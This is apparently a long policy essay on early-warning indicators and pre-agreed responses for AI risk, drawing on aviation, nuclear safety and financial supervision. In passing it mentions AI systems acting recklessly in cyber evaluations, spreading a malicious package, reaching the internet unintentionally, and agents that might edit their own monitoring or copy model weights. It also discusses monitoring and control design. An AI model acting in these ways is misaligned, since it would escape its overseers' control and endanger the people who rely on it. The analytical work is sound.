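Some disasters did have a close precursor. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency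 cooling, but recovered in time. The same valve failure and operator error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

Counts of small incidents have a weaker record of predicting serious accidents. When Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared US airlines in the 1990s, those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Good ratings can also mislead. Regulators regarded the Davis-Besse nuclear plant as a good performer until 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of its reactor.

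The cyber incidents fit this mixed picture. Anthropic had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, so the type of failure was familiar, but its severity was a surprise. The number of small incidents is a poor guide to when a disaster will happen. Small incidents seem most useful for identifying how one might happen, provided that someone works out which safeguards failed and tells others who rely on the same ones.

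Nuclear regulators have a way to use near misses without relying on totals. For each event at a US plant, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. An AI monitoring body could score the Philadelphia tip in a similar way. As an invented example, if the website's spam filter lets through 20% of false tips, and detectives fail to recognise 30% of those, the chance that the tip would have misled an investigation was 6%. Real percentages would be hard to estimate, but the method would take into account that the tip was stopped by the police website's safeguard, which Anthropic did not control, a fact that "minimal real-world impact" leaves out.

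## Measuring shared dependence and failures that spread between AI systems

The indicators described so far each concern one AI system or one company. Every company could have good readings while a danger grew in something they all share, such as a supplier. Macroprudential policy deals with the same problem in finance, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists firms' collective behaviour as one cause of it. For example, a bank that sells bonds to raise cash makes itself safer, but if 50 banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses and they all lose money.

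### How finance measures connections

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, traces systemic financial risk to five sources. Two are heavy borrowing and reliance on funding that lenders can withdraw quickly, which a supervisor can look for in a single firm's accounts. The other three are direct links between firms, common exposures and a lack of substitutes, which a supervisor can find only with the records of many firms.

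Supervisors track direct links by recording who owes money to whom. Suppose bank A has capital of 5 and has lent 8 to bank B. If B fails and repays nothing, A fails too, and A's own lenders then face losses. A supervisor with complete records can trace this chain before any bank fails. The main measures for substitutes are the number of alternative suppliers and the time it takes to switch.

Common exposures are less obvious, because two banks can fail together without ever having dealt with each other. One measure is cosine similarity, which compares how two banks divide their assets:

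similarity = Σ a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub> / (√Σ a<sub>k</sub>² × √Σ b<sub>k</sub>²)

Here a<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the shares of each bank's assets in category k. The result is 0 if the banks hold nothing in common and 1 if they hold the same things in the same proportions. Take three invented banks:

| | Property loans | Government bonds | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
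| Bank B | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Bank C | 0% | 60% | 40% |

A and B overlap only in property, so the numerator is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The denominator is 0.52, which gives a similarity of 0.69. The similarity is 0.46 for A and C and 0.31 for B and C, so the average across the three pairs is 0.49.

Now suppose C replaces its bonds with property loans. The average rises to 0.79, although C is as diversified as before, with 60% of its assets in one category and 40% in another. If each bank has capital worth 10% of its assets, a 20% fall in the value of property loans would bankrupt two banks before the change and all three after it.

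Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, calculated this measure for large US investment managers. Average similarity rose from 0.089 in the three years to late 2016, which they treat as the start of AI's influence, to 0.100 in the six years after. Index funds and the growth of a few very large technology companies could also have raised similarity. Meng and Chen control for both, but describe their evidence that AI caused the increase as only suggestive. Similarity jumped to 0.131 in the middle of 2020, too late to warn of that March's market crash.

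### The same measures for AI

Organisations that use AI depend on several layers of suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists five in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. A wide choice of applications can hide the fact that few suppliers provide the layers beneath them.

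Suppose ten hospitals use four AI products to read scans. Three of the products use the same base model, and all four run on one company's cloud. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares and equals 1 when there is a single supplier.

| Layer | Share of hospitals | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.26 |
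| Base model | 80%, 20% | 0.68 |
| Cloud | 100% | 1.00 |

A survey that covered only products would miss most of the dependence. Shared tools create the same problem. For example, Claude Mythos 5's malicious package spread through a public software repository.

Concentration measures work well for outages, but organisations can also fail together because their models make the same mistakes. A hospital that downloads a publicly available (open-weight) model and runs it on its own computers is safe from the developer's outages, but it shares the model's flaws with everyone else who runs a copy. Monitors therefore need a separate measure of how similar the models' errors are.

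An evaluator could measure shared errors by giving two models the same 1,000 cases. Suppose each model gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both models would fail on about 10 of the same cases. If they both fail on 60, the correlation between their errors is 0.56, and using the second model to check the first would catch at most 40 of the first model's 100 mistakes. Shared errors can also weaken control, because companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The test should include unusual cases, since two models can differ on routine work and still fail on the same hard problems.

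If 80% of hospitals needed the same model to read scans, switching it off would itself be a crisis. But a single developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, and the FSB notes that an institution with too many providers may find its systems hard to manage. High concentration is probably most dangerous when organisations have no practised alternative, so it would be useful to measure how long they take to switch in a drill, as well as how concentrated the market is.

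### What financial authorities can see

Financial authorities have gone further than most in trying to measure such dependence. The FSB's report distinguishes direct indicators from proxies, which give only indirect evidence. Its suggestions include these:

| Question | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| How much do institutions rely on outside AI? | Share of AI applications from third parties; share that use pre-trained models |
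| Which services are critical? | Registers of critical AI services and their providers |
| How concentrated is supply? | Number of critical services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group |
| Are there substitutes? | Cost and time to switch; price and performance of rival services |
| Could the whole sector suffer? | Share of the sector's assets at institutions that rely on third-party AI for critical operations |
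| Might institutions act alike? | Number of institutions that use each common model or data source (a proxy) |

The FSB has no direct indicator for the last question. Stress tests or measurements of how AI models interact would provide one, but neither is available yet. The FSB mentions a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. Outages could be useful natural experiments in other fields too. If hospitals' waiting times rise whenever one AI service goes down, the hospitals depend on that service, even if they don't report it in a survey.

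The FSB also surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The survey found large gaps. Definitions of AI vary, and some firms report a purchased model they have modified as third-party, while others report it as their own. Fewer than half of the respondents collect data every year, and none do so more often. Few assess how critical an AI service is, and those that do tend to rely on the institutions' own judgment. The survey found little evidence that authorities examine substitutes in depth. Many AI suppliers are outside the authorities' remit. The FSB could not identify specific indicators for misaligned AI systems, meaning those that depart from their developers' or users' intended standards.

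Two UK surveys show how regular data collection can track dependence on shared AI providers. Third parties supplied 33% of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-used model providers accounted for 44% of those firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly important to their business, so dependence was growing quickly but still mostly outside critical work. Two surveys are too few to establish a normal level, and a two-year gap is long for a market that changes this fast.

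In June 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about frontier models (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, he urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This advice is sensible while the indicators are so incomplete, because an organisation can prepare for a shared failure without being able to predict one.

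The European and British reports differ mainly in emphasis. Among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, Cecchetti and colleagues rank the difficulty of monitoring first, followed by concentration among providers and the uniformity of models. Their proposals include adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, labelling financial products that use AI, and giving supervisors more staff and computing resources. They also warn that complete human reliance on AI could lead to a loss of control.

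The Bank of England's 2025 report instead starts from where harm could arise: financial firms' core decisions, markets, AI suppliers and cyberattacks. The Bank plans to combine its regular AI survey with discussions in an AI Consortium and information from supervisors and markets. In 2026, it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was monitoring AI investment and development as well as adoption. Its survey supports the European ranking, since about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Those firms may not be able to answer detailed questions about what their AI depends on, so supervisors will probably need to get this information directly from the suppliers.

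### The AI Monoculture Index

Meng and Chen propose a single number for the danger that similar AI systems pose to financial markets:

AI Monoculture Index = adoption × similarity × feedback

Adoption is the proportion of institutions that use AI to make investment decisions. Similarity is how closely the AI systems' signals agree, from 0 to 1. Feedback is the fraction of an asset's pricing error that passes into its real value, for example because a company whose shares have fallen must pay more to borrow. If feedback is 0.28 and a share trades $10 below its real value, that value falls by $2.80 in the next period.

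With Meng and Chen's estimates, the index is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.118. The three inputs are much less certain than three decimal places would imply.

| Input | Estimate | Basis | Can anyone observe it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.70 | Growing similarity of investment portfolios | Partly, through surveys with differing definitions |
| Similarity | 0.60 | Returns vary 36% less among managers that disclose AI use than among others | Not from public data, but regulators could give firms' models the same cases |
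| Feedback | 0.28 | How long share prices stay away from estimates of real value | No; the estimate also picks up investors' ordinary learning |

In the model, the variation among AI users' returns shrinks by the square of their similarity, so a reduction of 0.36 implies a similarity of 0.60. This assumes that AI users' returns would otherwise vary as much as other managers' returns, but managers that disclose AI use may also resemble one another in size or strategy. The adoption estimate is based on how alike portfolios have become, so it partly measures similarity, which the index then counts again.

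Converting the index into losses requires a fourth number, the price impact, which is how far an order moves the price. Dividing the index by the price impact gives r, and each loss then causes a further loss r times as large, so the original loss grows by a total factor of 1 / (1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in a crash 18% to 54% larger. An index of 0.118 gives the low end of that range if the price impact is 0.78 and the high end if it is 0.34. A lower price impact therefore makes losses worse, which is odd because forced sales normally do more damage when each sale moves the price further. The paper calls the same quantity market depth in one place and the inverse of market depth in another, so it would be unwise to rely on the loss figures until this is resolved.

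The index may still be useful for tracking change if monitors publish its parts. A market with adoption of 0.90, similarity of 0.20 and feedback of 0.65 would also score about 0.117, but making its models more varied would help much less. Meng and Chen also predict that a market full of similar AI systems could be calmer than usual from day to day yet fall further in a crash, in which case low volatility would not be reassuring.

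Outside finance, the index can miss serious harm. If the hospitals' AI products all overlook the same kind of tumour, many patients suffer, but the index is zero because one wrong diagnosis does not cause the next and feedback is therefore zero. Adoption and similarity are enough to measure shared errors of this kind. Feedback should be measured separately where AI systems learn from one another's output or agents act on one another's messages.

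### AI investment as an ordinary financial risk

AI could also cause a financial crisis without any AI system malfunctioning if companies borrow heavily to build data centres and then earn too little to repay their debts. Existing indicators, such as Greenwood and colleagues' red zone for business credit and share prices, apply directly to this risk. National totals could miss some of it because much of the borrowing may cross borders. A crash could also cause the shared failures described above if it bankrupted an AI supplier that many organisations relied on.

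The latest official assessments describe a growing vulnerability but do not predict a crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to carry stress from one part of the financial system to another, though it judges that the UK system has been resilient so far. (Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products.) The Bank expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on very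 ambitious expectations of AI companies' earnings, and that euro area banks could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks even if their direct exposure is small. The Financial Stability Board warned in mid-November that AI companies' debts could become hard to repay if their valuations or revenues fall short, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

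## Linking an indicator to a response agreed in advance

The official warnings about AI companies' debts do not oblige anyone to act. One remedy is to decide beforehand how to respond to each reading of an indicator. The countercyclical capital buffer is finance's best-known attempt at this and the model for a detailed proposal for AI.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) turns the credit-to-GDP gap into a suggested amount of extra capital. As the gap rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the suggestion rises in a straight line from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

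suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a suggested buffer of 1.25%, which is $625 million for a bank with $50 billion of risk-weighted assets. The suggested buffer is zero below 2 points and stays at 2.5% above 10.

National authorities can choose a different figure. The committee admits that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". For example, the gap can rise just because national output has fallen. Authorities therefore have to publish the guide, compare it with other evidence such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions, and explain what they decide. This arrangement is called guided discretion. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, by economists at the BIS, defends it, arguing that the gap should inform supervisors' decisions without dictating them.

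Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, but a reduction takes effect at once. The buffer's main purpose is to give banks capital they can use up in a crisis while they keep lending, though it may also restrain the boom. Deciding when to release it is harder than deciding when to build it, because credit often keeps growing after trouble has started, while property and share prices tend to weaken long before. The committee leaves the release mostly to judgment.

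The British case shows that a correct signal can still lead to too small a response. *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy* (Giese, Andersen and colleagues) found that the gap would have given advance warning of all three episodes of British banking distress since the late 1960s. But according to Bank of England analysis cited in the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The guide stops at 2.5%, though authorities may go higher. By the Bank's estimate, an official who followed the guide exactly would have acted in time but set the buffer at least 1 percentage point too low.

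### Why many authorities keep a buffer in normal times

The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU and again when Covid-19 arrived. A credit boom caused neither event, and no credit indicator could have predicted them, so the buffer could help only if the Bank had built it up beforehand.

By November 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted, or were adopting, a "positive neutral" rate, a capital buffer that banks hold even when risks look ordinary. The rates ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. Hong Kong changed its law so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition for requiring the buffer. Authorities said they wanted more capital that they could release in a crisis, and wanted it to cover shocks such as pandemics. They also said that they might miss a growing risk or identify it too late.

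That last reason is a substantial concession, because the original design depended on supervisors seeing danger build up and having a year to prepare. A positive neutral rate is based on the expectation that they will sometimes see nothing. The indicator is still useful, since authorities can raise the buffer when credit booms. In a joint report with the European Central Bank, the European Systemic Risk Board (2025) noted that authorities using the approach did not expect it to increase the requirement at the peak of the cycle; they were mainly building the same protection earlier.

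The evidence that this helps in a crisis is still modest. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) cites only "some indications" that banks with more spare capital lent more.

An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the buffer level set for normal times, but the release would be harder to copy. Banks need their buffer most in a crisis, so authorities let them run it down. In an AI emergency, nobody would want a company to relax its controls on the system causing the trouble. The nearest equivalent to a releasable buffer is probably spare capacity, such as trained staff or a second supplier that a hospital can turn to when its usual AI service is switched off.

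### Mehta's system for frontier AI

Mehta applies the Basel approach to AI systems that companies use internally. In one half of the proposal, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious each report was and send it to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have instructions prepared in advance, such as isolating a network or withdrawing a system's access. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same jailbreak working at two companies.

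The other half sets safeguards according to three measures. "Effective Compute-at-Risk" estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. "Cumulative Red-Team Hours" counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

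red-team hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The weights are lower for testers who depend on the company or see little of the model's internals. The "Alignment Robustness Score", also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers pressure it or give it unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta works through the example of an invented research agent, Model X, which about 400 researchers use and which can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. Its training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85) and its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25). The central estimate of compute at risk is 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the rules use the upper end of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This puts Model X in the top risk tier, which starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

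| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so it fails both. The company must cut the agent's network access, suspend its access to the software pipeline, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta gives no formula for turning the three results into particular controls.

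Using the upper end of each range is a good idea because it discourages secrecy. Mehta says that Model X reaches the top tier because the company only partly disclosed the agent's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. Judging by the arithmetic, the uncertainty about reach is responsible instead. If full disclosure of the tools put autonomy at exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If reach were known to be 0.15, the upper estimate would be only 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, even with autonomy at 0.85. Reach is also easy to get wrong, as the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's cyber evaluations showed. Mehta partly allows for this by always keeping the reach of a very capable model above zero.

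### Do red-team hours measure safety?

Model X is 412 weighted hours short. Independent testers with full access could close the gap in 412 hours, and the company's own team could close it in 1,373. The total would be the same whether the testers found nothing, found a serious flaw every week, or only repeated old attacks. Red-team hours therefore measure effort. Mehta largely accepts this, describing the hours as a guide to how uncertain a company should be about its model, and suggests discounting repeated work.

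Hours of testing are still worth recording, because a clean result after ten hours is much weaker evidence than one after a thousand. But a regulator would also need to know what those hours produced. It could ask how many serious flaws testers found in their last 200 hours, and whether the fixes held when someone else attacked them. If testers were still finding new flaws at the same rate as at the start, Model X would need more testing, however long they had already tested it. The regulator could also plant known flaws and count how many the testers found.

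The robustness score comes closer to measuring safety, though only if the model does not recognise the tests.

### When should the controls tighten?

Mehta's Capability Surge Index is the recent growth of total compute at risk across the leading companies. Mehta supplements it with two faster inputs, results on tests of dangerous capabilities and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose the response, as under Basel. Controls would tighten when capabilities surged and relax in calmer periods.

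The index measures autonomy and reach against the industry leader. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous, each system's score would stay the same, and so would the main part of the index. If Model X stayed as it was while the leader became twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve. Its upper estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and it would leave the top tier, although it was just as dangerous as before. The moving scale, which Mehta presents as an advantage, may be useful for ranking companies, but a measure of build-up across the industry needs a fixed scale.

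Relaxing the controls when growth slows is also questionable, because a slowdown leaves existing systems as capable as they were. Mehta may be right that rules which visibly loosen are more likely to survive changes of government, but it would be safer to loosen them when companies have shown that their safeguards work.

### Limits of the comparison with banks

Mehta lists four ways in which AI differs from banking. They affect the proposal to different degrees.

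Auditors can check whether a bank's accounts balance, because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital. No similar equation exists for AI capability. Computing power is the easiest part to check, because purchases of chips and electricity leave records, but scoring autonomy and reach requires judgment. Mehta would use standard scoring tables, publish the company's score beside the standard one, and let outsiders audit both. This should make the scores more consistent, though a table applied consistently can still measure the wrong thing.

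Supervisors can also watch a bank's borrowing costs, which rise when lenders become nervous. Nobody continuously reprices the danger of an AI system in this way. Most of the harm from a disaster could fall on people who have no contract with the company, so even a well-informed investor might not charge the company for that risk.

A more serious difference is how quickly AI changes. Banks may have a year to meet a higher buffer, and in that time AI systems' time horizon would grow tenfold at its recent pace. Mehta therefore proposes measuring over weeks or a few quarters, and tightening controls as soon as a test gives a dangerous result. Such immediate tightening works only for controls that a company has already built and can turn on.

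Central banks can lend to sound banks in a panic, but no institution can restore control over an AI system once it is lost, so the protections in place beforehand matter more. Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers might look rigorous and give false assurance, and replies that a pilot would test them. For example, exercises would measure how quickly people assessed a staged incident and how many adopted the remedy. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but until it has results, a company's score should be grounds for adding safeguards, not for removing them.

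### What AI companies have promised

Several AI companies have written their own if-then commitments, in which they promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. The companies differ in how much they promise and in what exceptions they allow.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that the company did not weaken its existing protections but moved some future ones, such as very strong security against theft, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a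 careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The employee who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if its competitors made none. Both views can be true, but if the company may rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can't rely on it much in that situation.

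This table shows what crossing a threshold requires. The Anthropic row follows the July 2026 version, and the OpenAI rows follow the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Threshold | Required response | Does work have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI automates research or dramatically speeds up progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, public risk reports with outside review | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it cannot |
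| OpenAI: "High" capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | No release until they are in place |
| OpenAI: "Critical" capability | The same, and also during development | Unsafe development should not continue, whatever the release plans |

The July policy therefore did not require Anthropic to pause when it declared its research threshold met in November. The condition about a clear lead is hard to satisfy while several companies are developing models of similar strength. The condition about competitors is also weak, since if every company adopted it, each could continue because the others had continued.

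Basel deals with this problem through reciprocity. If Sweden sets a capital buffer of 2%, foreign banks must hold it against their Swedish loans too, so they can't undercut Swedish banks. Reciprocity is compulsory only for buffers up to 2.5%. AI companies have no equivalent arrangement, and according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

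The wording also leaves the companies discretion. OpenAI has to reduce risks "sufficiently", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse would have to give. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI could greatly speed up research without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed research down by as much. This may well be a better definition, but Anthropic chose it a few months before it had to apply it.

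### A threshold that changed what a company did

OpenAI's response to its Astra model in August 2026 shows that these commitments can matter. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

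Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so we can't tell how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

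The new monitoring includes an unusually clear default. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity rather than wait until everyone is convinced. The monitoring takes considerable computing power, about 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

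Anthropic has also acted before a threshold was clearly crossed. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. When a response is this small a burden, a company does not need to settle whether its model is just above or just below the threshold.

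### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible event?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that monitoring AI systems and intervening while they run can't make the worst events less likely. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. In their model, the probability that an irreversible event eventually happens depends only on its hazard rate, which is how likely it is to happen at any moment if it hasn't already. That probability is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening. Only measures taken beforehand, such as removing a dangerous ability or reducing dependence on one shared model, can lower it.

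A simplified version shows why. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, then

chance of the event within T years = 1 − e<sup>−hT</sup>

With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of the event is about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. Prevention that reduces the rate to 0.1% lowers those chances to 1% and 5%. A monitor that detects the event only after it happens doesn't change the rate, so it doesn't lower those chances. In this version, even good prevention only delays the event, because any constant rate above zero makes it almost certain eventually.

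The result depends on the assumptions. One is that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Another, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is that the arrival of the event does not depend on controls applied while the system runs. These assumptions amount to setting q, the share of attempts a monitor blocks before they succeed, at zero. If q were higher, the hazard rate would fall to (1 − q) × h. Blocking 90% of attempts would reduce it from 1% to 0.1%, the same reduction that prevention achieved.

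Some actions can finish before a monitor responds. An agent could publish instructions for a weapon in seconds, long before an alert that takes 30 minutes. Other actions, such as the long runs in Anthropic's cyber incidents, take long enough for a good monitor to step in. A monitor that holds each risky action until it has been checked is hard to classify, because it works while the system runs but prevents the action, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as monitoring.

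The assumption about timing can fail as well. If a company removes its agents' access to a server because of repeated near misses, the warning has lowered the hazard rate by prompting prevention. Monitoring can also limit reversible harms, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that runtime controls can work for these. Their numbers are illustrative, so the model doesn't estimate how much of the total risk is irreversible.

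Even with these exceptions, their argument is a strong reason not to rely on monitoring alone. They add that monitoring becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable, so a company has to keep improving it, whereas removing an ability altogether protects against stronger systems too. An agent that has no route to the company's model weights (the files that make up the model) cannot copy them, however clever it is. But abilities are often useful. A company can easily do without an agent that edits the software that monitors it, but may be reluctant to give up one that repairs its servers.

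### Matching the response to the signal

A noisy signal is best linked to responses that cause little disruption, can be scaled up in steps and can be undone. Suppose that one alarm in seven is correct and a company pauses training for two weeks after each one. It would lose 12 weeks to false alarms for every justified pause. That could be reasonable if the danger were severe. Permanently deleting a model after every alarm would be much harder to defend, as would suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals relied on.

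Protections need to be always on when a warning would come too late to be useful. This happens when the event is fast and irreversible, or when the protection takes longer to build than the indicator's lead time. For example, if a security upgrade takes a year, an alarm three months before the event comes too late to start it. Protections also need to be always on when the indicator is untested, because nobody yet knows how often it will miss an event.

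A company running AI agents could combine the two approaches like this:

| Evidence | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | Agents cannot copy model weights or change their own monitoring; tests run without a route to the internet; staff practise shutdowns | Never because of a good reading |
| One indicator passes its threshold | More logging and human review; another team repeats the test | After four weeks, unless the reading recurs |
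| Two unrelated indicators pass their thresholds | No new users or permissions; a two-week pause in training | When outside reviewers accept the explanation |
| Investigators confirm a serious prohibited action | Suspend the agents involved; warn others who use the same model | When the fix survives a staged repeat |

The last column, which lists when each response ends, matters as much as the others. Without an agreed end, managers may hesitate to start a response for fear that it will become permanent, or may abandon it as soon as a customer complains. The Basel Committee similarly advises authorities that release the buffer to say how long they expect the release to last, so that banks are willing to use the capital.

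## How financial watchdogs handled the warnings they had

Even a response agreed in advance depends on people recognising a signal and acting on it. Official inquiries have examined two cases where this largely did not happen: the IMF's work before 2008, and the US Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. Staff at both institutions had documented much of the danger beforehand.

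### What the IMF said before the crisis

One of the IMF's main jobs is to review its members' economies and warn them of risks. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined how well the IMF did this from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators looked at whether it had identified the vulnerabilities and told its members about them, but did not expect it to have predicted the date or size of the crisis.

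The IMF mostly failed to warn the countries at the centre of the crisis. In 2007 its staff described the main US banks as financially sound and expected a soft landing for the economy. They praised the light regulation that had let lenders develop new products, and thought German and Canadian banks compared poorly with their more profitable rivals. In a 2006 review of Britain, staff noted the growth of subprime lending and the banks' increasing reliance on borrowing from other financial firms, but still concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in the advanced economies. They considered how a fall in British house prices would affect consumer spending, but not how it would affect the banks.

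The IMF's one prominent warning was about a collapse of the dollar, which it feared would result from the large US trade deficit. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety. The evaluators suspect that staff noticed the evidence that fitted this fear and overlooked the rest. An organisation can therefore be vigilant and still miss a crisis because it is watching for a different one.

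The IMF also had an early warning system, the Vulnerability Exercise, but it left out the countries where the crisis began. It started in 2001 and covered only emerging economies. In September 2007 it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every covered country that later asked for an IMF loan programme. Some senior staff and board members had suggested adding advanced economies as early as 2003, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. After the crisis, staff designed a new version of the exercise and applied it to data from 2006. It rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk, but because staff designed it after the crisis, this is weak evidence that it would have worked at the time.

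### Those who did warn

Some economists saw the danger before the crisis. At the BIS, Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White argued in 2002 and 2003 that central banks should pay more attention to how their interest rates affected credit and asset prices. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave central bankers a more specific warning at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that new financial products and the way investment managers were paid encouraged excessive risk-taking. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and a full-blown crisis could follow. Lending between banks began to dry up two years later.

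The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website but did not change its work programme or its main reports. Most staff who explained this to the evaluators said that colleagues had thought such a crisis improbable. That was a poor reason to ignore the warning, because Rajan had also called the crisis improbable but very costly, and even a small chance of such an event can justify action. Others blamed a turf war in which some departments did not want Rajan to lead on financial questions.

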